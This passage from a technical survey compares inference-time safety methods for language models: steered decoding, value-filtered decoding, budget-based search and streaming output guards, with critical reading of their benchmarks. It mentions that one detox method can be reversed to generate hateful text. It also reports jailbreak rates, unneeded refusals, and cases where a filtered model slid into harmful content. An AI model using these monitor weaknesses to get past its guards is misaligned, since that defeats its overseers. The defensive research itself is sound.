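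Steering can keep text fluent but lose its meaning. When Liu and colleagues tested DExperts on rewriting sentences, they steered "Great food but horrible staff and very very rude workers!" towards a positive tone and got "A very nice restaurant". A support assistant steered in the same way might leave out bad news that a customer needs. Liu and colleagues also warn that the method can be used to generate hateful text, which only requires reversing the sign of $\alpha$.

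Detoxification can also make a model worse for some of the people it is meant to protect. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) examined several methods, including GeDi, and found that detoxification harmed models' handling of African American English and text that mentions minority groups more than their handling of white-aligned English. Stronger steering with GeDi widened the gap. The paper attributes this to the training data, where comments labelled toxic often contain dialect features and the names of minority groups. A second model that learns this association lowers the probability of harmless words along with abusive ones.

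Liu and colleagues acknowledge that toxicity classifiers such as Perspective API overestimate the toxicity of text that mentions minority identities or has minority authors, which is one reason they added human raters to their evaluation. They also call for detoxification that adapts to different users, such as people who have reclaimed a slur. Human raters make the evaluation less dependent on a biased classifier, but they don't correct the anti-expert, which learned from comments that human annotators had labelled toxic. If those annotators labelled comments toxic because of their dialect, DExperts will steer away from that dialect too.

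## Forbidding tokens that a second model scores as risky

Reweighting changes the generator's probabilities at nearly every token, even in replies that would have been fine without it. Value-filtered decoding, which Einbinder and colleagues published in May 2026, uses the companion's score only to decide whether a token is allowed. If the tokens the generator picks all score as safe enough, its text is unchanged.

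### A threshold instead of a weight

The operator chooses a threshold $c$ between 0 and 1. At each step the program masks every token whose value is below $c$ and rescales the rest:

$$q(v \mid \text{prefix}) = \frac{p(v \mid \text{prefix})\;\mathbf{1}[V(\text{prefix}+v) \ge c]}{Z}$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the token passes and 0 if it doesn't, and $Z$ is the total probability of the tokens that pass. This is the same operation as a grammar mask, except that it uses the second model's estimate instead of a parser to determine which tokens pass.

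In the refund example, the values were 0.1 for "refund", 0.9 for "check" and 0.6 for "replace". Setting $c = 0.5$ removes "refund" and raises the probability of "check" from 0.3 to 0.6 and of "replace" from 0.2 to 0.4. "Check" is still 1.5 times as likely as "replace", even though it is a good deal safer. The expected value rises from 0.44 to 0.78.

Among all distributions that avoid the tokens below $c$, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the generator's. The divergence is $\log(1/Z)$, which is about 0.69 here. For the same divergence, the exponential rule would reach an expected value of about 0.83, so it is the better choice if only the expected value matters.

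But a requirement on the average is looser than the filter's, which applies to every token separately. The exponential rule needs a $\lambda$ of only about 0.47 to bring the expected value up to 0.5, and this leaves "refund" with a probability of 42%.

Errors in the estimates also affect the two rules differently. An error changes the filter's output only if it moves a token across the threshold. In the refund example, every estimate could be off by just under 0.1 without changing the result. A slightly larger error could push "replace" below 0.5, and the program would then write "check" every time. With the exponential rule, any error shifts the probabilities a little. Einbinder and colleagues prove that if the estimates are off by at most $\eta$, the total variation distance from the intended distribution is at most $\tanh(\lambda\eta/2)$, or about 0.10 for $\lambda = 2$ and $\eta = 0.1$.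 The filter is therefore less sensitive to errors when most values lie far from the threshold, and more sensitive when many likely tokens have values close to it.

### Drawing until a token passes

Scoring the whole vocabulary at every step would be slow, so the program draws one token from the generator's distribution and scores the text with that token added. If the score is at least $c$, the program keeps the token. Otherwise it draws more candidates, up to $K$ in total (40 in the main experiments), and keeps the first that passes. An accepted token has the same probability as it would if the program masked the forbidden tokens and rescaled the rest.

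If all 40 candidates fail, the program falls back on the one with the highest score, even though that score is below the threshold.

With exact values, a filter never runs out of legal tokens once it has reached a prefix with a value of at least $c$. A prefix's value is the average of its extensions' values, so at least one extension must have a value at least as high as the prefix's. (The prefix "We will" has a value of only 0.44, so a filter with $c = 0.5$ would normally have blocked it one word earlier.) But the generator may rarely draw the legal tokens. If their total probability is 10%, all 40 draws miss them about 1.5% of the time. If it is 1%, all 40 miss them about 67% of the time. Estimated values cause further dead ends, because a learned model's scores may not average out correctly from one token to the next. A risky prompt can also start below the threshold.

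Each fallback puts a forbidden token into the text, so the theorems below no longer apply to that answer. Stopping instead would avoid the forbidden token, but the user would get only part of an answer.

### Two guarantees for exact values

The first theorem is that the filter can't lower the probability of a safe answer. A prefix's value is an average over the possible next tokens, and if that value is at least $c$, removing the tokens below $c$ can only raise the average. Applying the same argument backwards from the last token proves the result for the whole text. Every prefix the filter reaches also has a probability of at least $c$ of ending in safe text, though this guarantees only 10% when $c = 0.1$.

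The second theorem limits unnecessary interventions, some of which occur even when the estimate is correct. In the refund example, half of all replies continue with "refund", and a tenth of those are acceptable, such as "We will refund nothing until we have seen the kettle". That is 5% of all replies. Since 44% of all replies are acceptable, blocking "refund" interferes with 5/44, or about 11%, of the acceptable ones.

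For the general case, let $p$ be the probability that the generator alone would answer a given prompt safely, and let $V_t$ be the value after $t$ tokens. Then

$$P(V_t < c \text{ for some } t \mid \text{safe}) \;\le\; \frac{c}{1-c}\; E\!\left[\frac{1-p}{p} \,\Big|\, \text{safe}\right]$$

where the average on the right runs over the prompts of safe outputs. If $p$ is 0.95 for every prompt, a threshold of 0.1 disturbs at most about 0.6% of safe outputs, and a threshold of 0.5 at most about 5.3%. Risky prompts weigh heavily in the average. A prompt with $p = 0.5$ contributes 1, which is 19 times as much as one with $p = 0.95$. If every prompt had $p = 0.5$, the bound for $c = 0.5$ would be 100% and would say nothing.

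The proof follows a single number through the text, the likelihood ratio

$$S_t = \frac{P(\text{first } t \text{ tokens} \mid \text{unsafe})}{P(\text{first } t \text{ tokens} \mid \text{safe})} = \frac{1-V_t}{V_t}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

It measures how strongly the tokens so far point to an unsafe ending. Before the first token it is 1. Each new token $v$ multiplies it by $P(v \mid \text{unsafe})/P(v \mid \text{safe})$, with both probabilities also conditional on the text so far. If the text is going to end safely, $v$ comes up with probability $P(v \mid \text{safe})$, so the average multiplier is

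$$\sum_v P(v \mid \text{safe})\,\frac{P(v \mid \text{unsafe})}{P(v \mid \text{safe})} = \sum_v P(v \mid \text{unsafe}) = 1$$

On average, $S_t$ neither rises nor falls in safe texts. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale, and the standard example is a gambler's money in a fair casino. A gambler who starts with one dollar and can't borrow has at most a one-in-$k$ chance of ever reaching $k$ dollars. This is Ville's inequality. For the value to drop below $c$, $S_t$ has to exceed $\frac{1-c}{c}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$. With $c = 0.1$ and $p = 0.95$, that threshold is 9 × 19 = 171, so the chance is at most 1/171, which is the 0.6% above.

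### Calibrating a learned score

Nobody knows the exact values, so Einbinder and colleagues estimate them with a three-layer probe. They had the generator write 16 or 24 answers to each of 5,000 prompts, labelled every answer safe or unsafe, and trained the probe to predict the label from each token position.

The probe ranks answers well, scoring the safe answer above the unsafe one about 95% of the time from the first quarter of the text alone. Its probabilities are less reliable, differing from the actual rates by 13 to 20 percentage points on average. Probabilities this inaccurate don't form a likelihood ratio, so the martingale argument fails. A single score that is too low anywhere in a safe answer triggers an intervention, and a noisy probe has hundreds of chances to produce one.

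To restore control, the researchers set the threshold by experiment, using a method called conformal risk control:

1. The generator answers a set of held-out prompts without a filter, and the researchers keep only the safe answers.
2. The probe scores every token of each answer, and the program records the lowest score. The filter would have disturbed that answer only if this score is below the threshold.
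3. The operator picks a tolerable rate of unnecessary interventions, $\alpha$. The program then sets the threshold as high as it can while at most $\lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor - 1$ of the $n$ recorded scores fall below it.

On HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations that Anthropic released, about 860 of 1,000 held-out answers were safe. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the formula sets the threshold so that 42 of the 860 scores fall below it. A new safe answer then has at most a 5% chance of triggering an intervention, averaged over possible calibration sets. The measured rate stayed close to $\alpha$ throughout the tests.

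This guarantee holds for any probe, even one that returns random numbers. A random probe would disturb 5% of the safe answers and catch hardly more than 5% of the unsafe ones. Calibration therefore controls false alarms but does not guarantee that the filter will prevent any particular share of unsafe answers. The guarantee requires that new safe outputs statistically resemble the held-out ones, so the operator has to calibrate again if users start asking different kinds of questions.

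### How the filter performed

The main baseline is controlled decoding, the exponential rule from Mudgal and colleagues, run with the same probe. The table gives the share of answers that a judge model rated safe on HH-RLHF and two other sets of prompts. Many of the prompts ask for something harmful.

| Prompts | Generator alone | Controlled decoding | Value filter | Filter's α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
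| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% | 0.45 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% | 0.85 |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% | 0.65 |

The filter did better on all three, but controlled decoding ran with $\lambda = 0.2$, the weakest of the five settings the researchers tried elsewhere in the paper. In the refund example, that setting would lower the probability of "refund" only from 50% to 47%. The researchers chose it so that the two methods' average estimated values would match. That choice suits a test of robustness to noise but doesn't show how safe controlled decoding can get. Most of these figures have standard errors of about two percentage points, so only the gap on PKU-SafeRLHF is clearly larger than chance would explain.

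The same experiment added random noise to the probe's scores. Across three datasets and five noise levels, including zero, the filter was safer than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 cases. But on PKU-SafeRLHF, the filter's safety rate fell from 93.5% to 85% when the noise was as large as the variation in the scores.

Across the full range of settings, the filter's clearest advantage was that its answers stayed closer to the generator's own than the other methods' answers did. At the same level of safety, its answers were about as helpful as theirs or somewhat more helpful, except on PKU-SafeRLHF, where it had no such advantage.

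The calibrated rate $\alpha$ makes a large difference. These are the results on HH-RLHF with 40 candidates per token:

| α | Answers unchanged | Judged safe | Judged helpful | Fallback rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.2% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.25 | 63.6% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.45 | 44.2% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 4.5% |
| 0.65 | 31.4% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.85 | 12.8% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 68.0% |

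At $\alpha = 0.05$ the filter changed about 17% of the answers but did not measurably raise the share of safe answers above the generator's 84%. The filter disturbs 5% of safe answers, which accounts for only about 4 of those 17 points. The other 13 points or so must come from the 16% of answers that would have been unsafe. The probe apparently detected most of these, but the filter mostly replaced them with other unsafe answers. A likely reason is that such a low threshold still allows tokens that will probably lead to an unsafe answer. This is a rough estimate from separate samples, but the results on BeaverTails are similar.

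The gains in the first table therefore came from settings that allow the filter to disturb 45 to 85% of safe answers. The researchers advise against 0.85, the setting that produced the largest gain. On HH-RLHF, the fallback rate at 0.85 was as high with 80 candidates as with 10, which suggests that the probe scored nearly every plausible token below the threshold and that drawing more candidates wouldn't have helped.

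Einbinder and colleagues report that the competing methods changed every answer. This overstates the contrast, at least for controlled decoding. That program draws 40 candidates and picks one at random, so it would rarely reproduce the generator's original text even without steering. The same problem affects the comparison of how similar the answers are.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both labeled the probe's training data and judged the final answers, so the evaluation would reward a probe for learning that model's mistakes. The researchers agreed with the judge on 91.4% of 280 examples, after repeatedly revising its instructions to improve agreement with human labels. The 8.6% disagreement is about as large as some of the gains. The judge also had to mark any answer containing an explicit slur as unsafe, even if the answer quoted the slur to condemn it. A judge unrelated to the probe's training,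 or human raters, would make the results more convincing.

The judge had instructions to count moral refusals as unhelpful, so an answer that declined to explain carjacking lost points. Part of the fall in helpfulness from 50% to 42% therefore comes from the filter blocking harmful answers, as intended.

The paper gives examples of both success and failure. Asked for tips for an aspiring jewel thief, Mistral-7B-Instruct began to offer "some advice for those with a fascination for heists". The filter blocked "advice", the model wrote "tips" instead, and the answer turned to jewelry appraisal. In another case, the model was refusing to discuss Molotov cocktails until the filter changed its wording. The answer then claimed an educational purpose and started to describe one. The first theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the average over many answers and assumes exact values.

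### Rejecting text that resembles bad examples

A filter can also work without a trained value function. *A Framework for Real-time Safeguarding the Text Generation of Large Language Model* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes LLMSafeGuard, which compares the growing text with a collection of unsafe examples. An existing model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if the texts are unrelated. LLMSafeGuard rejects a candidate whose similarity to any unsafe example is 0.3 or more.

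LLMSafeGuard uses beam search, which develops several likely texts in parallel. When it rejects a candidate, the next most likely one takes its place, and if every candidate fails, the program returns to the previous check. It also skips checks when the text looks harmless. The number of tokens until the next check is

$$\left\lceil 2^{200\,(0.3 - s)} \right\rceil$$

where $s$ is the lowest similarity among the current candidates. At 0.3 or above the program checks every token, at 0.29 every fourth, and at 0.28 every sixteenth.

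The first test used GPT-2 Medium and 284 prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations. The average toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.788 to 0.124, compared with 0.393 for GeDi. Perplexity rose from 5.60 to 7.85, while GeDi raised it to 28.96. Generating a 50-token text took 0.51 seconds instead of 0.12.

In the second test, LLaMA-13B continued passages from popular books. Forbidding risky tokens shortened the longest sequence its output shared with the original from an average of 11.1 tokens to 4.0, a drop of 64%. (The paper's text gives 56.2%, which doesn't match its table.) Telling the model not to plagiarize lowered the average only to 10.1.

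LLMSafeGuard can apply a new rule without training, using only examples of what to avoid. This suits copyright because the operator can supply the protected text itself, as the researchers did. For other rules, the method assumes that unsafe text resembles the examples and that safe text doesn't. A new kind of threat may resemble none of them. Since embeddings mostly capture what a text is about, "I can't promise a refund" could easily have an embedding similar to those of actual promises. The score also describes the text so far rather than predicting how it will end, so neither theorem for value-filtered decoding applies. Dong and colleagues tested only prompts likely to cause trouble, so it's unclear how often LLMSafeGuard rejects harmless text.

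### A budget for harm

*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim in this family of methods. Its method, InferenceGuard, is meant to generate safe answers "almost surely", which in mathematics means with probability 1.

It gives each answer a budget for harm. A cost model charges for unsafe text as the generator writes it, and the program tracks what is left:

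$$b_{t+1} = \frac{b_t - k_t}{\gamma}$$

Here $b_t$ is the remaining budget, $k_t$ is the cost of the latest token, and $\gamma$ is a number just below 1 that makes later costs count slightly less. The experiments started with a budget of 10. An answer counts as safe if it finishes within the budget.

To prove this, suppose that running out of budget carries an infinite penalty. Any way of choosing tokens that might run out, with probability above zero, then has an infinite expected penalty. So if the best way of choosing tokens has a finite expected penalty, its probability of running out is zero.

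This is correct, but it rests on strong assumptions. Costs must never be negative, because otherwise an answer could go over the budget and later come back under it. Yet many of the average costs in the paper's results are negative, which is hard to reconcile with this assumption if the same scores were used for the budget. The program must also find the best possible way of choosing tokens, but in practice it can only search for a good one. Finally, an answer counts as safe if the cost model gives it a low cost, even when the model has missed its harm.

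Ji and colleagues' program works with blocks of 32 tokens. It samples 128 blocks, scores them and continues from the best quarter. In one version, a critic with about 0.7 billion parameters uses the generator's internal states to predict whether the finished answer will stay within budget. Blocks that fail get a large but finite penalty. If no block passes, the program samples a second round, in which it avoids the tokens that the failed blocks had at the same positions, even harmless ones. It accepts the second round even if it contains no safe block. This fallback breaks the guarantee in the same way as the fallback in value-filtered decoding.

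On test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, the share of answers within budget rose from 29.5% to 91.0% for Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and from 75.9% to 100% for Beaver-7B-v3, which did. The method's theorem rules out answers that go over budget, yet 9% of Alpaca's still did. Ji and colleagues used the same cost model to guide the search and to judge which answers were safe. The method raised Alpaca's average time per answer from 1.1 seconds to 71. They didn't test it against jailbreaks, and they leave open whether their guarantees would hold in that case.

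## Watching the output as it appears and stopping it

InferenceGuard is slow because it scores many continuations that readers never see. A streaming guard scores only the answer the generator is writing, and it can stop a bad answer but can't improve it.

### Two classifiers on one language model

Stream Qwen3Guard, the streaming guard that the Qwen Team released in 2025, is a Qwen3 language model with two small classifiers, called heads, on its last layer. One head judges the user's prompt, once, when the prompt is complete. The other judges the response at every token. Each has its own weights but works the same way. It takes the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ and computes

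$$\mathbf{x} = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(W_{\text{pre}}\mathbf{h}), \qquad \mathbf{y}_{\text{risk}} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_{\text{risk}}\mathbf{x}), \qquad \mathbf{y}_{\text{cat}} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_{\text{cat}}\mathbf{x})$$

LayerNorm rescales the numbers to a standard range. $\mathbf{y}_{\text{risk}}$ gives the probabilities of three labels: safe, controversial and unsafe. $\mathbf{y}_{\text{cat}}$ gives the kind of harm, such as violence or self-harm. "Controversial" covers text that one operator might allow and another might not. The guard counts such text as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

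The generator and the guard receive the prompt at the same time. If the operator's software lets the conversation go ahead, it passes each new token to the guard as soon as the generator emits it. The guard doesn't reprocess earlier tokens, so its total work grows roughly in proportion to the length of the answer. A guard built for finished text would have to reprocess all the text so far at each check.

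### From a label for the answer to a label for each token

The response head needs a label for every token, but safety datasets usually label only whole answers. Having people label each token doesn't work well because annotators often disagree about the exact token at which an answer becomes unsafe, so the Qwen Team generates the labels automatically.

Suppose an answer labeled "unsafe" begins "Mix the bleach with vinegar". The program cuts the answer off after each token and has several language models write continuations. The finished-text version of Qwen3Guard then classifies each completed text. If at least 85% of the texts are unsafe or controversial, the token fails this test. The test estimates the value function by simulation, and a token fails if its estimated value is 0.15 or less. In a pilot, the 85% threshold agreed well with human annotations.

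Using simulation alone would mark some tokens as unsafe too early. After "Mix the bleach with", 18 of 20 continuations might be dangerous even though nothing harmful has appeared yet. So a larger model, Qwen3-235B, reads each suspect prefix and judges whether it is already unsafe, under instructions not to predict the rest. The first token that fails both tests is the boundary. That token and all later ones get the answer's label, and all earlier tokens are labeled safe.

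The resulting guard mostly learns to react to harm that is already in the text. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, train Anthropic's output classifier to forecast instead. Every prefix inherits the label of the full answer, as in FUDGE, and the training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathrm{BCE}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

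Here $y$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and $t_{1:T'}$ is the text up to token $T'$. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) penalizes predictions far from the label. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which keeps the classifier close to a language model.

If the training data contain both warnings and instructions about bleach, "Mix the bleach with vinegar" should get an intermediate score. Because a forecasting guard acts on a prediction, it can stop an answer before anything harmful appears, but it will also stop some answers that would have turned out fine.

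Sharma and colleagues also tried training on the highest score so far instead of the current score, and they report that this improved performance. The change matches how the guard works, since one score above the threshold ends the answer and later scores can't undo that.

### Acting on a flagged token

A guard that checks every token has many chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flagged one safe token in a thousand, and these errors were independent, it would interrupt 39% of safe answers that are 500 tokens long. Stream Qwen3Guard therefore acts only if two tokens in a row are unsafe or controversial. With independent errors, this would lower the figure to about 0.05%. But errors at neighboring tokens probably occur together, which would make the real benefit smaller.

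The Qwen Team compared the streaming guard with the version that reads finished text, using the F1 score. F1 combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged texts that are unsafe) with recall $R$ (the share of unsafe texts that the guard flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The table gives average F1 on responses, out of 100.

| Guard size | English, finished text | English, streaming | Chinese, finished text | Chinese, streaming |
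|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 82.0 | 79.2 | 84.9 | 81.9 |
| 4B | 83.7 | 81.8 | 87.3 | 84.9 |
| 8B | 83.9 | 81.1 | 87.1 | 85.0 |

Judging unfinished text lowers scores by two or three points on average. The loss is larger on XSTest, a benchmark that tests for exaggerated caution, where the 8B guard drops from 93.7 to 88.9. The averages also overstate how well both versions would do in use, because they take the better of the strict and loose modes on each benchmark, while an operator has to choose a mode without knowing the answers.

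To measure the guard's delay, annotators marked the sentence where each of 813 responses first became unsafe or controversial. In about 86% of cases, the first token the guard flagged was in that sentence. The researchers had already removed responses on which annotators disagreed, so these were probably the easier cases.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is harder to judge because it is informal and unstructured. On 569 outputs that included reasoning, the guard detected unsafe content within 128 tokens in only 66.8% of cases. A program that displays tokens immediately can show the user a fairly long paragraph in 128 tokens.

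### Reading the generator's own states

Some streaming guards are probes on the generator itself. Kelp, which Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, developed at Alibaba, is a larger relative of the probes in earlier sections, with 20 million parameters. A simple probe looks only at the newest token's hidden state. Kelp also keeps a memory $s_t$ of the risk so far and updates it at each token:

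$$s'_t = (1 - z_t)\odot s_{t-1} + z_t \odot \hat{s}_t$$

The candidate $\hat{s}_t$ combines the current hidden state with parts of the old memory. The gate $z_t$ holds numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the candidate replaces the old memory, so a strong sign of harm can overwrite the memory at once, while a weak one changes it slowly. The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of vectors. A final linear layer turns the memory into a risk score.

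Kelp also pushes the memory slightly further in the direction it is already moving, to anticipate rising risk. During generation, this adds only 1/2048 of the latest change, so it probably has little effect.

Kelp is trained without token labels. The last ten tokens of each answer get the label of the whole answer, and the first ten are treated as harmless. For the tokens in between, the loss penalizes frequent changes in the score and any fall in estimated risk. This training method is therefore based on the assumption that a harmful answer starts out harmless, turns harmful and stays that way.

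Li and colleagues also built a benchmark, StreamGuardBench, because older tests mostly use stored answers from other models or toxic text that people wrote. They gave prompts from four safety datasets to ten open models, five of which also accept images, and collected 268,000 pairs of prompts and responses. Developers can then test a guard on answers from the model it is supposed to protect. A language model, Kimi-K2, labeled most of the responses, judging each one as a whole. The benchmark can therefore measure whether a guard stops the right answers but not whether it stops them at the right moment.

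Its streaming score counts an answer as flagged if even one token is flagged. The table shows the streaming F1 for text from Qwen3-8B on WildGuard and S-Eval, and for text from a related vision model on the other two datasets.

| Guard | WildGuard | S-Eval | MMSafetyBench | FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, a small text classifier | 76.6 | 87.6 | 77.0 | 78.6 |
| DSA:PLR, an earlier probe | 49.8 | 78.4 | 71.0 | 74.6 |
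| ShieldHead, an earlier probe | 33.1 | 72.9 | 71.0 | 74.6 |
| Kelp | 83.3 | 92.5 | 80.2 | 80.3 |

The 15.61-point lead that Kelp reports is its average lead over DSA:PLR. RoBERTa, a type of classifier from 2019 that reads only the text, comes within about four points of Kelp. The memory and the special loss seem to help much only when combined. On WildGuard, a basic probe scored 49.8, compared with 50.9 when only the memory was added, 41.2 when only the loss was added, and 83.3 with both.

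Kelp added 0.42 milliseconds per token, or 1.9% of the generation time. However, it has to match the model that generates the text. A version for Qwen3-8B worked nearly as well when trained on Qwen3-14B's answers, but noticeably worse when trained on Llama's.

The same paper compares stopping with steering. Without protection, 16.5% of responses on the WildGuard test were harmful. SafeDecoding, which adjusts the odds of the opening tokens, reduced this to 14.4%, and Kelp to 2.0%. SafeDecoding affected only the first one or two tokens in this test, so harm that began later got through. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 7.74 to 7.61 with SafeDecoding and to 7.66 with Kelp. The comparison favors Kelp in that the researchers replaced each flagged response with a stock refusal, whereas in a live conversation the user might already have read the beginning.

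### A streaming guard without token labels

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, argue that a guard model for finished text has already learned what it needs to monitor text as it streams. To classify the finished text, it must detect signs of risk along the way, and these should be visible in its hidden states. The researchers look for these signs with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a hidden state as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given token. Individual features often correspond to recognizable concepts.

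The method runs safe and unsafe conversations through the guard and records the highest value that each feature reaches in each one. It then gives feature $j$ the weight

$$w_j = \frac{a_j - b_j}{c_j + d_j}$$

where $a_j$ and $b_j$ are the feature's averages over the unsafe and the safe conversations, and $c_j$ and $d_j$ are the corresponding standard deviations. A large weight means that the feature is reliably stronger in unsafe ones. The program keeps the best features, typically 32. During generation it multiplies each feature's value at the current token by $w_j$, adds up the results and stops the answer if the total is above a threshold. Only the conversations need labels, so an operator can adapt the guard to a new rule without annotating tokens.

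NExT-Guard reached an average F1 of 84.3 on three sets of responses, while the best rival streaming guard, the 4B Stream Qwen3Guard, scored 77.0. The whole lead comes from SafeRLHF, where the scores were 88.8 and 63.7. The two were nearly equal on Aegis 2.0, and NExT-Guard was 3.4 points behind on BeaverTails. The Qwen Team had already warned that safety benchmarks follow different policies, so a large gain on one of them may mostly reflect a better match with that benchmark's definition of "unsafe".

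NExT-Guard's lead on user prompts, 90.8 against 84.4, is even less convincing. The Qwen scores in this comparison are close to those the Qwen Team published for loose mode. The team reports that in strict mode the 4B streaming guard averages 90.7 on the same three datasets.

The method is also not strictly "training-free," because the paper's main setup trains an autoencoder on the 8B Qwen guard, although the paper recommends using public ones. The hidden states come from that guard, not the generator, so the operator still has to run a second model with 8 billion parameters.

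### Predicting the rest before blocking

A token-by-token guard may stop at "overdose" in a text about preventing overdoses. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adds a second check for such cases. When Stream Qwen3Guard flags a token, a copy of the same model with a small trained add-on summarizes how the text will probably continue. The copy then reasons about the text and the predicted continuation together and gives a verdict. The program blocks the answer only if both models' verdicts are "unsafe".

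The researchers used GPT-4o to write training examples of such predictions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to discard those that didn't match the real continuation. They tested the system on sensitive but harmless requests and on jailbreaks, with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 as generators, and used GPT-5 to judge the results.

| Guard | Unneeded refusals, GPT-4o | Unneeded refusals, DeepSeek-R1 | Successful jailbreaks, GPT-4o | Successful jailbreaks, DeepSeek-R1 |
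|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 28.4% | 19.4% | 17.2% | 8.6% |
| Stream Qwen3Guard 8B | 11.4% | 11.3% | 24.0% | 15.9% |
| FreoStream 0.6B | 7.2% | 9.4% | 12.5% | 6.4% |
| FreoStream without prediction | 28.7% | 20.9% | 12.0% | 6.5% |

The last row shows that the whole drop in unneeded refusals comes from predicting the continuation. A larger guard would achieve much of the same drop, but the 8B version also let more jailbreaks through.

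The improvement against jailbreaks comes from a change in how the researchers train the underlying guard. They compute one update $g^s$ from data with token-level safety labels and another, $g^r$, from the reasoning examples, and keep only the part of $g^r$ that points in the same direction as $g^s$:

$$g^{SA} = g^s + \lambda_1\, \frac{\langle g^r, g^s\rangle}{\|g^s\|^2 + \varepsilon}\; g^s$$

The brackets denote the inner product, which is large if the two updates point the same way, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Both terms are multiples of $g^s$. If the program applies this formula to all the weights at once, the reasoning examples change the size of each step but not its direction. The gain may therefore come more from the extra safety training than from anything the guard learns from the reasoning.

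Wang and colleagues report that the second opinion adds little delay because it runs while the generator keeps writing. If the program displays the new text in the meantime, the user can read past the flagged token before the result arrives. If the program holds the text back, the user has to wait for a check that can run to 1,024 tokens.

### Holding back one sentence

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) displays only text that it has checked. The program collects the generator's tokens in a hidden buffer until punctuation marks the end of a sentence. While the guard judges the text up to that point, the generator writes the next sentence into the buffer. If the guard approves, the user sees the finished sentence. Otherwise the program stops the answer or has it revised.

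The delay is small if the guard checks each chunk before the generator finishes the next one. In a simulation, an average response had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing the generator for every check would add 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. At speeds up to 160 tokens per second, ten tokens take at least 62.5 milliseconds to write, so with the buffer only the last check adds delay. At 320 tokens per second, the guard falls slightly behind and the total delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds.

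The user also must wait for the first chunk before anything appears. Ten tokens is a short sentence, so the wait would be longer in text with long sentences.

SentGuard is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fine-tuned on StreamSafe, a dataset of 62,000 complete and partial conversations. Many of the partial ones are cut off close to the sentence where harm begins. On average across five benchmarks, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe ones. Yu and colleagues also prompted GPT-5.5 to do the same job without special training, and it flagged 66% of unsafe responses within two sentences and wrongly flagged 18% of safe ones.

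Stopping early also saves computation. Depending on the benchmark, SentGuard reached its decision after processing between 5% and 27% of an unsafe response, so the generator produced between 64 and 451 fewer tokens.

### Single tokens or whole sentences

Checking every token lets a guard stop a response as early as possible. But Yu and colleagues argue that one more token often adds too little meaning to judge, so a token-level guard wavers and raises false alarms. The table uses their results to compare guards on four benchmarks that they didn't create. In each cell, the number before the slash is the share of unsafe responses that the guard flagged within two sentences, and the number after it is the share of safe responses that it wrongly flagged.

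| Benchmark | SentGuard | Qwen3Guard 8B, streaming | Qwen3Guard 8B, finished-text version |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.5% / 7.9% | 76.6% / 10.8% | 79.8% / 14.0% |
| Safe-RLHF | 98.3% / 15.2% | 92.0% / 15.3% | 95.0% / 20.2% |
| XSTest | 92.3% / 4.6% | 89.7% / 3.8% | 91.0% / 5.2% |
| WildGuardTest | 88.7% / 4.5% | 52.8% / 4.0% | 71.5% / 7.9% |

The false-alarm rates don't support the case against token-level guards. On average across these four benchmarks, the token-level guard wrongly flagged 8.5% of safe responses and SentGuard wrongly flagged 8.1%. The token-level guard did slightly better on two of the four. SentGuard's advantage is speed, although speed is supposed to be the strength of token-level guards.

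That advantage may come from the training data. When Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard only on complete responses, it flagged 61.3% of unsafe WildGuardTest responses within two sentences. Adding partial responses to the training data raised this to 88.7%, even though the guard judged whole sentences in both cases. The increase accounts for most of SentGuard's lead over the token-level guard on WildGuardTest. The two Qwen models in the table are more alike, and the token-level one was slower but raised fewer false alarms. Neither paper trains the same model on the same data at both levels, which would be a cleaner test.

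Researchers also disagree about whether a guard should stop a response before any harm appears. Fang and colleagues had annotators mark the unsafe tokens in 300 responses. Stream Qwen3Guard and SCM-7B, two guards with token-level training, tended to stop before the first unsafe token, while NExT-Guard stopped closer to it. Fang and colleagues take this as a sign that the other guards react to keywords. But Yu and colleagues' measure gives full credit for flagging an unsafe response in its first sentence, even if the harm comes later. A user who never sees the harmful part is no worse off for an early stop, so how often a guard stops safe text is better evidence of overreaction. FreoStream's tests show this problem for the small Qwen guard, with 28.4% unneeded refusals for GPT-4o.

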